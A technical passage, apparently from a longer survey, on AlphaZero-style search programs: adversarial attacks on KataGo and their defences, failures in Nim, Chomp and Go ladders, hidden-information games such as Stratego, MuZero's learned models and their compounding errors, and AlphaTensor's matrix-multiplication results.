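In the lost games, KataGo usually estimated its winning chance at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. A search can correct a wrong evaluation only if some of its simulations reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, and here those positions lie at the end of a long sequence of moves. Every earlier leaf contains the same ring, and the network misjudges them all in the same way, so averaging over more of them does not reduce the error.

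The selection rule makes the problem worse. When every move seems to win, PUCT divides the simulations roughly according to the priors, and a network that doesn't detect the danger to the ring is unlikely to give a high prior to the move that would save it. Extra simulations still help a little because deeper searches sometimes reach the capture in time, which is why the attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 72%. But 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

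### Defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo running only 32 simulations per move. But after about 1,150 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the patched network running 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's own training, which by then included more of the dangerous positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the current defender, and the defender then played 18% of its training games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines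 information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate any two points directly. With 32,768 simulations per move, the transformer program played at about the level of the best humans.

| Defended program | Its simulations per move | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
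| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table captured a ring, but the rings and the groups inside them differed in size and shape. People barely notice these differences, yet a defender trained on one version often failed against the next. The attacker that won 42% of its games used about a quarter of the defender's training computation. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation and without access to the earlier defenders, won 81% of its games when the defender ran 512 simulations, but only 4% when it ran 4,096.

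One attacker exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 KataGo. It induced KataGo to give up two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions kept KataGo from recapturing, which brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but won less often when KataGo searched longer.

The defences did make attacks harder. Training against any fixed attack also takes little computation, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect the programs. But finding the attacks takes much more, and in the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Convolution cannot be the sole cause of the weakness, because the transformer was vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because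 a program that only plays opponents that judge positions as it does may never test a misjudgment they share.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the attack, its estimated chance of success was 24% against their network, down from 70% against a purely convolutional one. They did not train a new attacker against their network in this test, and the earlier defences also held up well until somebody trained a new attacker against them.

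### Nim

Nobody can list all the positions KataGo misjudges, because the true values of most Go positions are unknown. In a solved game such as Nim, researchers can check every move. Nim players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If each heap is written as a sum of different powers of two, the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when every power appears an even number of times across the heaps.

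In Nim, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 can be written as sums of distinct powers of two, which are 1, 2+1, 4+1, 4+1 and 8+1. The 8 and the 2 appear once each, and the 1 appears five times. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 9 to 2, after which every power appears an even number of times.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its value network distinguished won from lost positions with about 90% accuracy on five heaps and just over 60% on six. On seven, it did little better than guessing, and the policy network's first choice was almost no better than a random move.

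Search often failed to correct these errors. In the position above, the policy network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. After more than 4 million simulations, the winning move had received only about nine visits. Those visits must have returned low values, since one high value would have drawn more simulations to the move. In a position with six heaps, the network gave its wrong choice a lower probability, and the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations. From the starting position with seven heaps, the search found none of the three winning moves after 4 million simulations.

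Nim is hard for a network because no part of the position is informative without the rest. Suppose each heap contains one counter. The player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd, so someone who can check all but one of 100 possible heaps can only guess who will win. In Go or chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually tell who is ahead. Gradient descent improves a network by strengthening features that already predict the answer slightly, and an odd-or-even (parity) rule offers almost no such features. Self-play also mislabels many of the training positions, because weak players blunder.

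If the value network rates every position near 0, the search gets a useful signal only when it reaches the end of the game. Otherwise, the training target largely repeats the network's own priors, and training stops improving the network.

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on five-heap Nim. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each of the 3,840 possible positions. With the same search and training, the table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, though its values were no better. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy was then to take one counter at a time, which does not depend on parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. These results suggest that parity is the obstacle, but they cover only a small recurrent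 network, which reads the heaps in sequence, and a modest amount of training. Zhou and Riis do not claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim.

*Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every position. In Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two, after which neither side has any real choice. A program can become a champion by memorising that move, yet be unable to judge other positions from the same game. Self-play from the starting position rewards champions, and the attacks on KataGo work by steering the game away from the positions it plays well.

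Strong chess programs also fail in some positions. Zhou and Riis describe one from a game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves, a mate that an alpha-beta program would find almost at once. Leela's network gave the right first move a prior of 16.5%, but its search had still not found the mate after a million positions.

### Connect Four and Chomp

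The Nim study used an impartial game, meaning one in which both players always have the same moves available. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compares Chomp, which is also impartial, with Connect Four, which is not. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares, and each player in turn picks a square and removes it together with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. A theorem shows that every position in an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

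The study compared an ordinary AlphaZero program with one trained using an extra loss term that raised the probability of the moves an exact solver rated best. Self-play, search and value targets were the same for both. Each program then played 60 games against itself, and the solver checked the moves.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | ordinary | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
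| Connect Four | with solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | ordinary | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | with solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | ordinary | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | with solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 |

In Connect Four, the ordinary program made its first mistake around the second move on average, and around the sixth with the solver's help. In one sample game it opened in the wrong column and gave away the forced win. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the moves counted as mistakes would not have changed the result. In Chomp, the ordinary program's first move was wrong in every game. Giving it the last three positions as input, an idea Riis had proposed for Nim, did not help.

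The ordinary program did play perfectly in sample games on square Chomp boards. On these boards, the first player can remove everything except the top row and the left column, then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Comparing the lengths of the two arms is much easier than following the general rule for rectangles.

The supervised program's perfect record on the 10×11 board covered only games from the starting position. It chose a best move in 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves, so it was closer to a champion than to an expert. Its method also requires a solver, which larger games such as Go do not have.

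Self-play produced many wrong training labels. In Connect Four, the player to move won from 14% of the positions that the solver scored as lost for that player, because the opponent missed the winning line. This may help explain why AlphaZero's values in the same game were less accurate than those Boige and colleagues obtained without a tree. The programs trained on only 7,000 games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four, and might do better with longer runs.

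### Ladders

Long forced sequences cause a related difficulty in Go. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group, the other extends it by one stone to escape, and the threat repeats as the stones zigzag across the board. The group escapes if a friendly stone lies in the ladder's path. Otherwise, the attacker captures it at the edge. AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders only late in its training.

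In a ladder, as in the D-chain, no position along the way reveals the final result, so the search must follow the correct move at every step with little but the priors to guide it. If a ladder lasts 40 moves and the network gives the right move a prior of 0.9 each time, about 1.5% of the simulations reach the end, or 24 out of 1,600. With priors of 0.8, the expected number is 0.2. A small drop in the network's confidence is therefore enough to keep the search from finding the result, and the network learns ladders well from its training targets only once it can already follow them.

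The value network could learn to recognise the outcome of a ladder in Go directly, but it has to relate stones on opposite sides of the board. A convolutional layer of the usual size passes information only one point further in each direction. According to Ju and colleagues, earlier research had found that AlphaZero-style programs still misread some ladders after training. Their mixed network recognised ladders correctly in 80% of cases from human games, against 59% for the convolutional one. KataGo avoids much of the problem with an extra input that marks the stones a ladder can capture, so its network does not have to learn to identify them.

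### Games with hidden information

The methods described so far assume that both players see the whole position. When some facts are hidden, the program cannot determine which position to put at the root. It can guess the hidden facts many times, search each guess as an ordinary game and average the results, but this can give the wrong answer.

Suppose an opponent has hidden a coin in one hand. The player can take a sure 0.5 or guess the hand, which scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong. In each simulated game, the search has access to the coin's location and picks the correct hand, so it values guessing at +1. The real value is 0, because the player must make the same choice whichever hand holds the coin.

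Hidden information also makes a move's value depend on the player's habits. A bluff works only if the opponent cannot be sure that it is one. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports the researchers' explanation that each bluff is worth less the more often a player bluffs. Good players therefore have to randomise their moves in the right proportions. AlphaZero would be predictable because it typically plays the move its search visited most.

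Stratego is a hard test of this kind because so much of the game is hidden. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. The best poker programs reason about every hand an opponent might hold, which is feasible with the 1,326 possible hands of Texas hold'em but not with Stratego's more than 10^33 arrangements. Google DeepMind (2022) gave up tree search for its Stratego program, DeepNash, which did not reach the level of the best humans.

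*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not change during that time. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against visitors. *Nature* published the result of the Niemeijer match in September 2026.

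| Part | AlphaZero | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | self-play from scratch | self-play from scratch |
| Network | policy and value | policy and value, with separate networks for the setup and the moves |
| Moves in training games | chosen by search | drawn from the network's policy |
| Policy training | imitates visit counts | raises the probability of moves that did better than expected |
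| Hidden information | none | a belief network guesses the opponent's pieces |
| Search during play | a growing tree | rollouts of fixed length, followed by one update of the policy |
| Final move | most visits | a random draw from the updated policy |

The training rule is closer to the self-play stage of the 2016 AlphaGo than to AlphaZero. In games with hidden information, such a rule can cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Sokota and colleagues prevented this by penalising policies that put too much weight on a few moves and by limiting the size of each policy update. They began with large updates and strong penalties and reduced both during training. Reducing the penalty too fast brought quick gains but left the program predictable and easy to exploit.

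Before each move, the belief network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. For every candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements, using its own policy for both sides, and the value network evaluates the resulting positions. In the match, it used 1,000 rollouts of 40 moves, which took about 1.3 seconds. It then adjusts the policy toward the moves with the best averages, with penalties for straying too far from the network's policy or from random play. Grill and colleagues found a similar compromise between results and priors in AlphaZero's visit counts, but this program uses it only to choose a move and never as a training target.

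Training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost. Similar programs beat top players at a smaller version of Stratego and outperformed earlier programs at the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, that was also trained on the results of self-play instead of search. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

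## Searching with a learned model instead of known rules

AlphaZero's search depends on a program that can apply the rules of chess or Go exactly, thousands of times a second. The search uses the rules to determine the position after each move, to restrict the priors to legal moves, and to stop and score a line when the game is over. A program that plays a video game from the screen, or controls a robot, usually has no exact simulator. It can take an action and see the result, but it cannot go back and try a different action from the same starting point, which a tree search does hundreds of times per move.

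MuZero keeps AlphaZero's search and training loop but learns the model of the game that it searches with. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested it on three board games and 57 Atari video games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The work was later published in *Nature* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020, *MuZero*). MuZero searches without the rules, but it still plays its training games in the real environment, which supplies the legal moves in the current position, the next position and the final result.

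### Three functions in place of the rules

MuZero's network consists of three functions, which the program trains together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. In Go it reads the last eight board positions, and in Atari the last 32 screen images and actions.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
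- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns priors and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

Before each move, the program applies h once to get the hidden state at the root. A simulation then follows PUCT down the tree as usual, but the nodes hold hidden states instead of positions. At the edge of the tree, the program applies g once to create a new node and f once to evaluate it. A simulation therefore takes about as much computation as one in AlphaZero.

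Atari games award points along the way, so the backup step has to add up rewards. MuZero discounts later rewards by a factor γ = 0.997 per step. Suppose a simulation takes two actions with predicted rewards of 1 and 0 and reaches a leaf with a value of 10. The first action's return is 1 + 0.997 · 0 + 0.997² · 10 = 10.94, and the second's is 0 + 0.997 · 10 = 9.97. Scores differ widely between games, so PUCT's bonus would be too large in some and negligible in others. MuZero therefore rescales the action values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. If these are 4 and 12, a value of 10 becomes 0.75.

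Inside the tree, the search can play illegal moves or continue past the end of a game. The program removes illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree it relies on the priors, which soon fall close to zero for moves that never occur in the training games. For steps after the end of a game, the training data repeat the final result, so the network learns to return the same value however far the search continues.

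### Training by unrolling

AlphaZero's network learns from single positions, while MuZero learns from short sequences because g has to work when the search applies it repeatedly. Suppose the program samples move 30 of a stored Go game. It encodes the position before that move with h, then feeds g moves 30 to 34 of the real game in order, without showing the network any of the later positions. This gives six hidden states. f has to predict the search policy stored at move 30 from the first state, the policy stored at move 31 from the second, and so on up to move 35. It must also predict the game's result from each state.

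With K = 5 unrolled steps, the loss is

l = Σ_{k=0..K} [ l^p(π_{t+k}, p^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) ] + c‖θ‖².

Here p^k, v^k and r^k are the policy, value and reward that the network predicts after k steps, and π, z and u are their targets. The policy target is the search policy, and the reward target is the observed reward. The reward term starts at k = 1 and is omitted in board games. Gradient descent passes each error back through every application of g and then through h, so an error in the policy predicted for move 35 also changes how the network encodes the position at move 30.

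Atari games can last 30 minutes, too long to wait for a final score. The value target there adds up the next ten observed rewards and then uses the search's own estimate ν of the position ten steps later:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ⁹u_{t+10} + γ¹⁰ν_{t+10}.

The hidden state only has to support correct predictions of rewards, values and policies. No term in the loss compares it with the real position, so it need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen. The network can therefore ignore a moving background that never affects the score. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning in it gives the same values as planning in the real environment.

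People cannot read MuZero's learned states directly, and a few numbers per step give the model little information from which to learn how a game works. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found that also training the model to reconstruct the observations made it slightly more accurate but did not change MuZero's behaviour much.

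### Results in board games and Atari

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. It slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go, even though its network used 16 residual blocks per evaluation and AlphaZero's used 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the search tree stores useful computation. AlphaZero evaluates every position from scratch, whereas MuZero computes each hidden state from the previous one, so the hidden state of a node five moves deep has passed through 96 blocks.

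MuZero's learned model also worked well in searches much longer than those used in training. Training searches took about 0.1 seconds, and in Go the learned model performed about as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator in searches of up to 10 seconds per move.

In Atari, a score of 0% means random play and 100% means the level of a human tester. The table compares MuZero with the best earlier programs, neither of which used search. The second version, MuZero Reanalyze, repeatedly searches old positions with the latest network to get fresh policy targets.

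| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. The medians differ by only about 6%, and a few games with very high scores dominate the means, so the advantage is clearest with less data. Even 200 million frames amount to 39 days of continuous play. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human testers averaged 4,753 points. A player must take a long series of correct actions there before the first reward, and a model trained without any rewards cannot guide a search towards one.

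Search during play helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off, and the network already played well without search. Training on search results mattered more. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training targets in Ms. Pac-Man with those of Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values without search, the program learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

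### Many actions, chance and little data

PUCT needs a prior for every legal action, which is impossible if an action is a set of continuous forces. Dividing each force into steps makes the number of actions finite, but a robot with 21 joints and three settings for each still has more than 10 billion possible actions. Sampled MuZero draws a small number of actions from the policy network at each node and searches only those. If the program draws 20 actions and 5 of them are the same, that action's prior in the search is 0.25. The policy then trains on the visit counts of the sampled actions, and the next samples come from the improved policy. A good action with a probability of 0.05 is missing from 36% of samples of 20, so learning takes many searches. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) applied Sampled MuZero to Meta-World, a set of simulated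 robot tasks.

MuZero cannot represent chance events such as a coin toss, because its dynamics function returns a single next state for each action. Suppose that after the toss a player may bet, winning 1 on heads and losing 1 on tails, or pass and score 0. A good player bets only on heads, so the position before the toss is worth 0.5. But every bet in that player's games wins, so a model given only the actions learns that betting scores +1, and a search from before the toss will overrate the position. Stochastic MuZero separates each step into the program's action and a chance outcome with learned probabilities. Its tree has separate branches for heads and tails, so the search can bet after heads and pass after tails.

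EfficientZero reduces the amount of data needed. It learns each Atari game from 100,000 decisions, which is just under two hours of play and 500 times less than MuZero Reanalyze had. Its main addition is a consistency loss. After unrolling the model for k steps, EfficientZero takes the real observation from k steps later in the stored game, encodes it with h, and trains the unrolled state to match. This gives the dynamics function a much richer training signal than rewards and values alone. EfficientZero also predicts the sum of rewards over several steps, so the model need not get the exact moment of each reward right. Its reported median score is 109% of the human testers' level. A 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, adds sampled actions and Gumbel search and handles continuous control.

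### What search contributes to learning and to play

MuZero uses search to produce policy targets, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves when the finished program plays. Hamrick and colleagues tested these uses separately on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. Their baseline looked only one step ahead to produce its policy targets and let the policy network choose every move. They report median scores across tasks, scaled so that random play is 0% and full MuZero is 100%.

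| Full search supplies the targets | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses moves at test time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Each use of search in training adds about 20 points, and together they add 44. Better targets mattered more in Go, Sokoban and one of the control tasks, while better training moves mattered more in the other five tasks. Search at test time added little in most tasks but was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program must swing up a two-part pendulum. The median therefore understates the value of search in games like Go, the kind AlphaZero was built to play.

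Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of one, two, three or five steps while keeping the number of simulations the same, and measured the strength of the resulting policy network. In most tasks the limit hardly mattered, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. Using PUCT only at the root and sampling moves from the policy network below it made a difference only in Go. More simulations generally improved training, although too many made it worse in several tasks.

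At test time, raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points, probably because errors in the learned model accumulate. Replacing the model with the real simulator raised the score by only about 2 points. Performance collapsed when breadth-first search, which ignores the priors, replaced tree search. This happened even with the real simulator, whose rules are exact, so the cause was the value function, which was inaccurate for positions that the policy rarely reaches.

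### AlphaZero and MuZero compared

*MiniZero* compares AlphaZero and MuZero using the same small network design, 600,000 training games and 200 simulations per move. They reached similar strength in 9×9 Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger in Othello. This may be because a single Othello move can flip pieces all over the board, so the next position is harder for MuZero's model to predict than in Go, where most moves add one stone. In training with Gumbel search and only two simulations per move, MuZero was the weakest of the six programs in Go, perhaps because such short searches give the model too little to learn from.

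In Atari, where only MuZero can run, 50 simulations gave the best result in 40 of the 57 games. But in Gravitar, a space game whose surroundings change abruptly between missions, two simulations did better than 50. The researchers attribute this to the model drifting further from the real game as the tree deepens. In the shooting game Phoenix, more search made the program too cautious. With 50 simulations, it hid at the edge of the screen to avoid the final enemy's fire and never scored the points for defeating that enemy.

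The researchers also increased the number of simulations during training, from 2 to as many as 200, while using the same total computation as a constant 16. This produced stronger programs in both board games, since early searches rely on a network that has learned almost nothing. Across the Atari games, however, the average score fell from 396% to 360%.

### Errors that grow with depth

A small error in one predicted state carries over into the next. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by comparing the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned. They trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The error grew with the length of the sequence, even when the actions came from the program's own policy. It was also larger for sequences that the policy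 would rarely choose, so MuZero's models are not value-equivalent in practice.

This limits how much a search can improve the policy, because the search needs accurate predictions for actions that the policy does not yet favour. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network with rollouts inside the model. With equal priors for all actions, search in the learned model failed completely in Breakout and in the lunar-landing task. With the trained priors it beat the raw policy in both control tasks, though by much less than search with the real simulator, and it did not beat the raw policy in Breakout. The priors in MuZero thus not only save simulations but also keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

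In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into images, which made the model's errors visible. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the images stayed accurate for several steps and became blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout blurred or vanished much sooner. The model's values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. In one Gomoku search tree, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the value still favoured Black.

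MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because the search averages many values. In Go, the average value over 15 successive predicted states was much closer to the truth than single predictions, because some were too high and others too low. In Pong, the errors were mostly in the same direction, so averaging did not reduce them. Guei and colleagues argue that UCT still converges when errors average to zero, but the attacks on KataGo succeed because its errors do not average to zero. In Guei and colleagues' tests, more simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, while performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell after a few thousand simulations.

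### How search amplifies errors

Coulom measured an upward bias when he took the maximum of noisy estimates, and this bias grows with the number of actions compared. If every action is worth 0.5 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 10 estimates is on average 0.15 too high, and the highest of 1,000 is 0.32 too high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that MuZero may therefore keep choosing branches where its model is too optimistic, and recommends checking the accuracy of its values at each depth. AlphaZero's search can correct an overrated move by looking at the real positions that follow it, but MuZero's search looks at more output from the same model.

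A more accurate model does not always make search helpful. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added search to MR.Q, a program that normally acts without it, and tested it on simulated robots. The search samples sequences of three actions and scores them with a learned model and value function. MR.Q's scores fell in almost every task, although its model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which benefits from the same search.

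On a standard set of robot tasks, where 1 is the score of an older reference program, adding search to MR.Q lowered its score from 1.46 to 0.67. The cause was a mismatch in the training data. The search chose the actions, but the value function learned to evaluate the actions that the policy network would have chosen, and it overestimated the values of other actions. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by training ten value functions and always using the lowest of their estimates, which raised the score with search to 1.54. On another set of tasks, the corrected program still scored slightly below MR.Q without search. MuZero is less exposed to this mismatch because its value targets use estimates from the search and its policy learns to imitate the search.

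Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, also build caution into the tree search by allowing for a range of possible rewards and transitions instead of trusting one model. They prove that the error at the root shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) after n simulations, the same rate that Shah and colleagues proved for ordinary search.

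Restricting a search to options that the data covers well can do more harm than the model errors it is meant to guard against. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) found this for the drafting stage of team video games, in which two sides take turns picking characters. The study used simulated worlds in which the true strength of every team is known. Errors in the learned value function lowered the search's results by 1.6 points on average, and by up to 6 in some worlds, but the search did not systematically overrate the teams it picked. Restricting it to teams that the data covered well lowered the results by 2.7 points.

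## Algorithm discovery and formal proof

Unlike the video games that MuZero plays, some problems outside games have exact rules that a program can apply at will, but no opponent and no board. Finding a faster way to multiply matrices is one example, and proving a theorem is another. A researcher can turn such a problem into a one-player game by specifying four things:

- a state, which records the partly built solution
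- a set of moves, each of which adds one piece to it
- a reward, which is higher for a shorter or faster solution
- a checker, a program that decides whether a finished solution is correct

A proof checker correctly labels every attempted proof, just as the rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game, so a program can train on its own successful proofs without learning from invalid ones.

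Without an opponent, however, the program loses the gradual increase in difficulty that self-play provides. A game of Go between two beginners still has a winner, but a beginner at theorem proving may fail at every attempt and learn nothing. The designers of the systems below each had to find another source of early successes. The search is easier in one respect, because no opponent is trying to refute the solution and one successful sequence of moves is enough.

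### Matrix multiplication as a game

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight scalar multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, with some extra additions. The saving grows when a program splits large matrices into blocks and applies the method recursively, because each multiplication saved at the top level is a multiplication of whole blocks. A method that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications handles N×N matrices in time that grows as N^(log_n R), which is N^2.807 for Strassen's.

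Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, described AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero that searches for such algorithms. It represents matrix multiplication as a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2×2 input matrices with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, and a product with entries c₁ to c₄, the tensor has a 1 at position (i, j, k) if a_i·b_j is a term in c_k, and a 0 everywhere else. The tensor has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

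A multiplication method with R multiplications is a way to write this tensor as a sum of R rank-one terms,

T = Σ_{r=1..R} u^(r) ⊗ v^(r) ⊗ w^(r).

Each term represents one multiplication. The vector u gives the linear combination of a's to use, v gives the linear combination of b's, and w gives the entries of the product that the result contributes to. The term's entry at position (i, j, k) is u_i·v_j·w_k.

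The game starts from the tensor T. On each move, the player chooses u, v and w, and the program subtracts the resulting term from the tensor. The player wins when the tensor is all zeros. The subtracted terms then add up to T, so they form a correct multiplication method. Each move loses the player one point, so methods with fewer multiplications score higher. If the tensor is still not zero after 125 moves, the game stops and the player loses further points equal to an upper limit on the number of terms still needed.

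Strassen's method shows why the player must look ahead. One of its seven terms multiplies (a₁ + a₄) by (b₁ + b₄) and adds the result to c₁ and c₄. Subtracting this term from the tensor removes two of its eight ones but puts −1 in six positions that held zeros. The tensor now has twelve non-zero entries, although the player is one move closer to a seven-move solution.

### AlphaTensor's search and its made-up problems

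AlphaTensor's vectors contain only whole numbers from −2 to 2, but this still allows 5^48 moves for 4×4 matrices, or about 10^33. The network therefore samples 32 moves at each new position, and the search considers only those, as in Sampled MuZero. The search chooses among them with PUCT, using 200 simulations per move at first and 800 later. The order of the terms doesn't affect their sum, so a seven-term solution can be played in 5,040 orders. AlphaTensor merges positions that hold the same tensor, so these orders can share statistics.

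The search also values positions differently from AlphaZero. The network predicts a range of possible scores, and the search uses the average of the most optimistic quarter. Suppose one move always leads to 50 multiplications, while another leads to 55 three times in four and to 47 otherwise. The second move is worse on average but better for somebody who needs to find a good method only once.

To give the network early successes, Fawzi and colleagues trained it to reproduce known solutions for 5 million generated tensors. Finding the terms that add up to a given tensor is hard, so they picked random terms first and added them up to make each tensor. These examples made up 90% of the training data for the first 10,000 training steps. After that, 70% of the data came from the program's own games.

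AlphaTensor also played in about 100,000 coordinate systems at once and needed to succeed in only one of them. The same multiplication has a different tensor in other coordinates, but the minimum number of terms stays the same, and a solution is easy to convert back to the original coordinates.

The supplement to the paper shows what happened to the best method for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic when Fawzi and colleagues removed single components:

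| Component removed | Multiplications in the best method found |
|---|---|
| none | 49 |
| random reordering and sign changes | 53 |
| changes of coordinates | 58 |
| the program's own games | 60 |
| made-up solved problems | 64 |

Without training on random tensors, AlphaTensor did no better than the schoolbook method, which uses 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. The version trained only on random tensors, without its own games, still used its network to guide a tree search. No version was tested without the search, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the network could have found alone.

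### AlphaTensor's records and the methods that beat them

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on this in 50 years. The team tried to turn the new method into one for ordinary numbers by choosing a plus or minus sign for each coefficient, but a logic solver proved that no choice of signs works. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. By combining the methods AlphaTensor found, the team improved the records for more than 70 matrix sizes up to 12×12.

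AlphaTensor can also optimise speed on a particular chip if the reward includes a measured running time. For matrices of size 8,192 on one of Google's TPUs, the method it found was 10.3% faster than the standard method, while Strassen's was 6.6% faster than the standard. AlphaTensor's method used as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but the additions suited the chip's compiler better.

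Other methods have since beaten several of the records:

| Matrices and arithmetic | Before 2022 | AlphaTensor | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, ordinary | 49 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve, 2025) |
| 5×5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 (2022), 93 (2025), both by flip graphs |
| 5×5, ordinary | 98 | 98 | 93 (flip graphs, 2025) |

Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published the 95 only days after the AlphaTensor paper. Their flip-graph method starts from a known method and alters it at random, without a neural network. If two terms share a vector u, then

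u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w),

so a program can exchange the left side for the right without affecting correctness. After many such exchanges, two terms sometimes become similar enough to merge, which saves a multiplication. Moosbauer and Michael Poole reached 93 by looking only at methods with a certain symmetry, which makes the space to search much smaller.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program that looks for decompositions by numerical optimisation, and keeps the versions that score best. It does not search over the terms. Its 48-multiplication method used complex numbers, but other researchers soon found one that does not need them. AlphaTensor prompted this work, but a random walk improved on some of its results, so the records are weak evidence that the problem needs a learned tree search.

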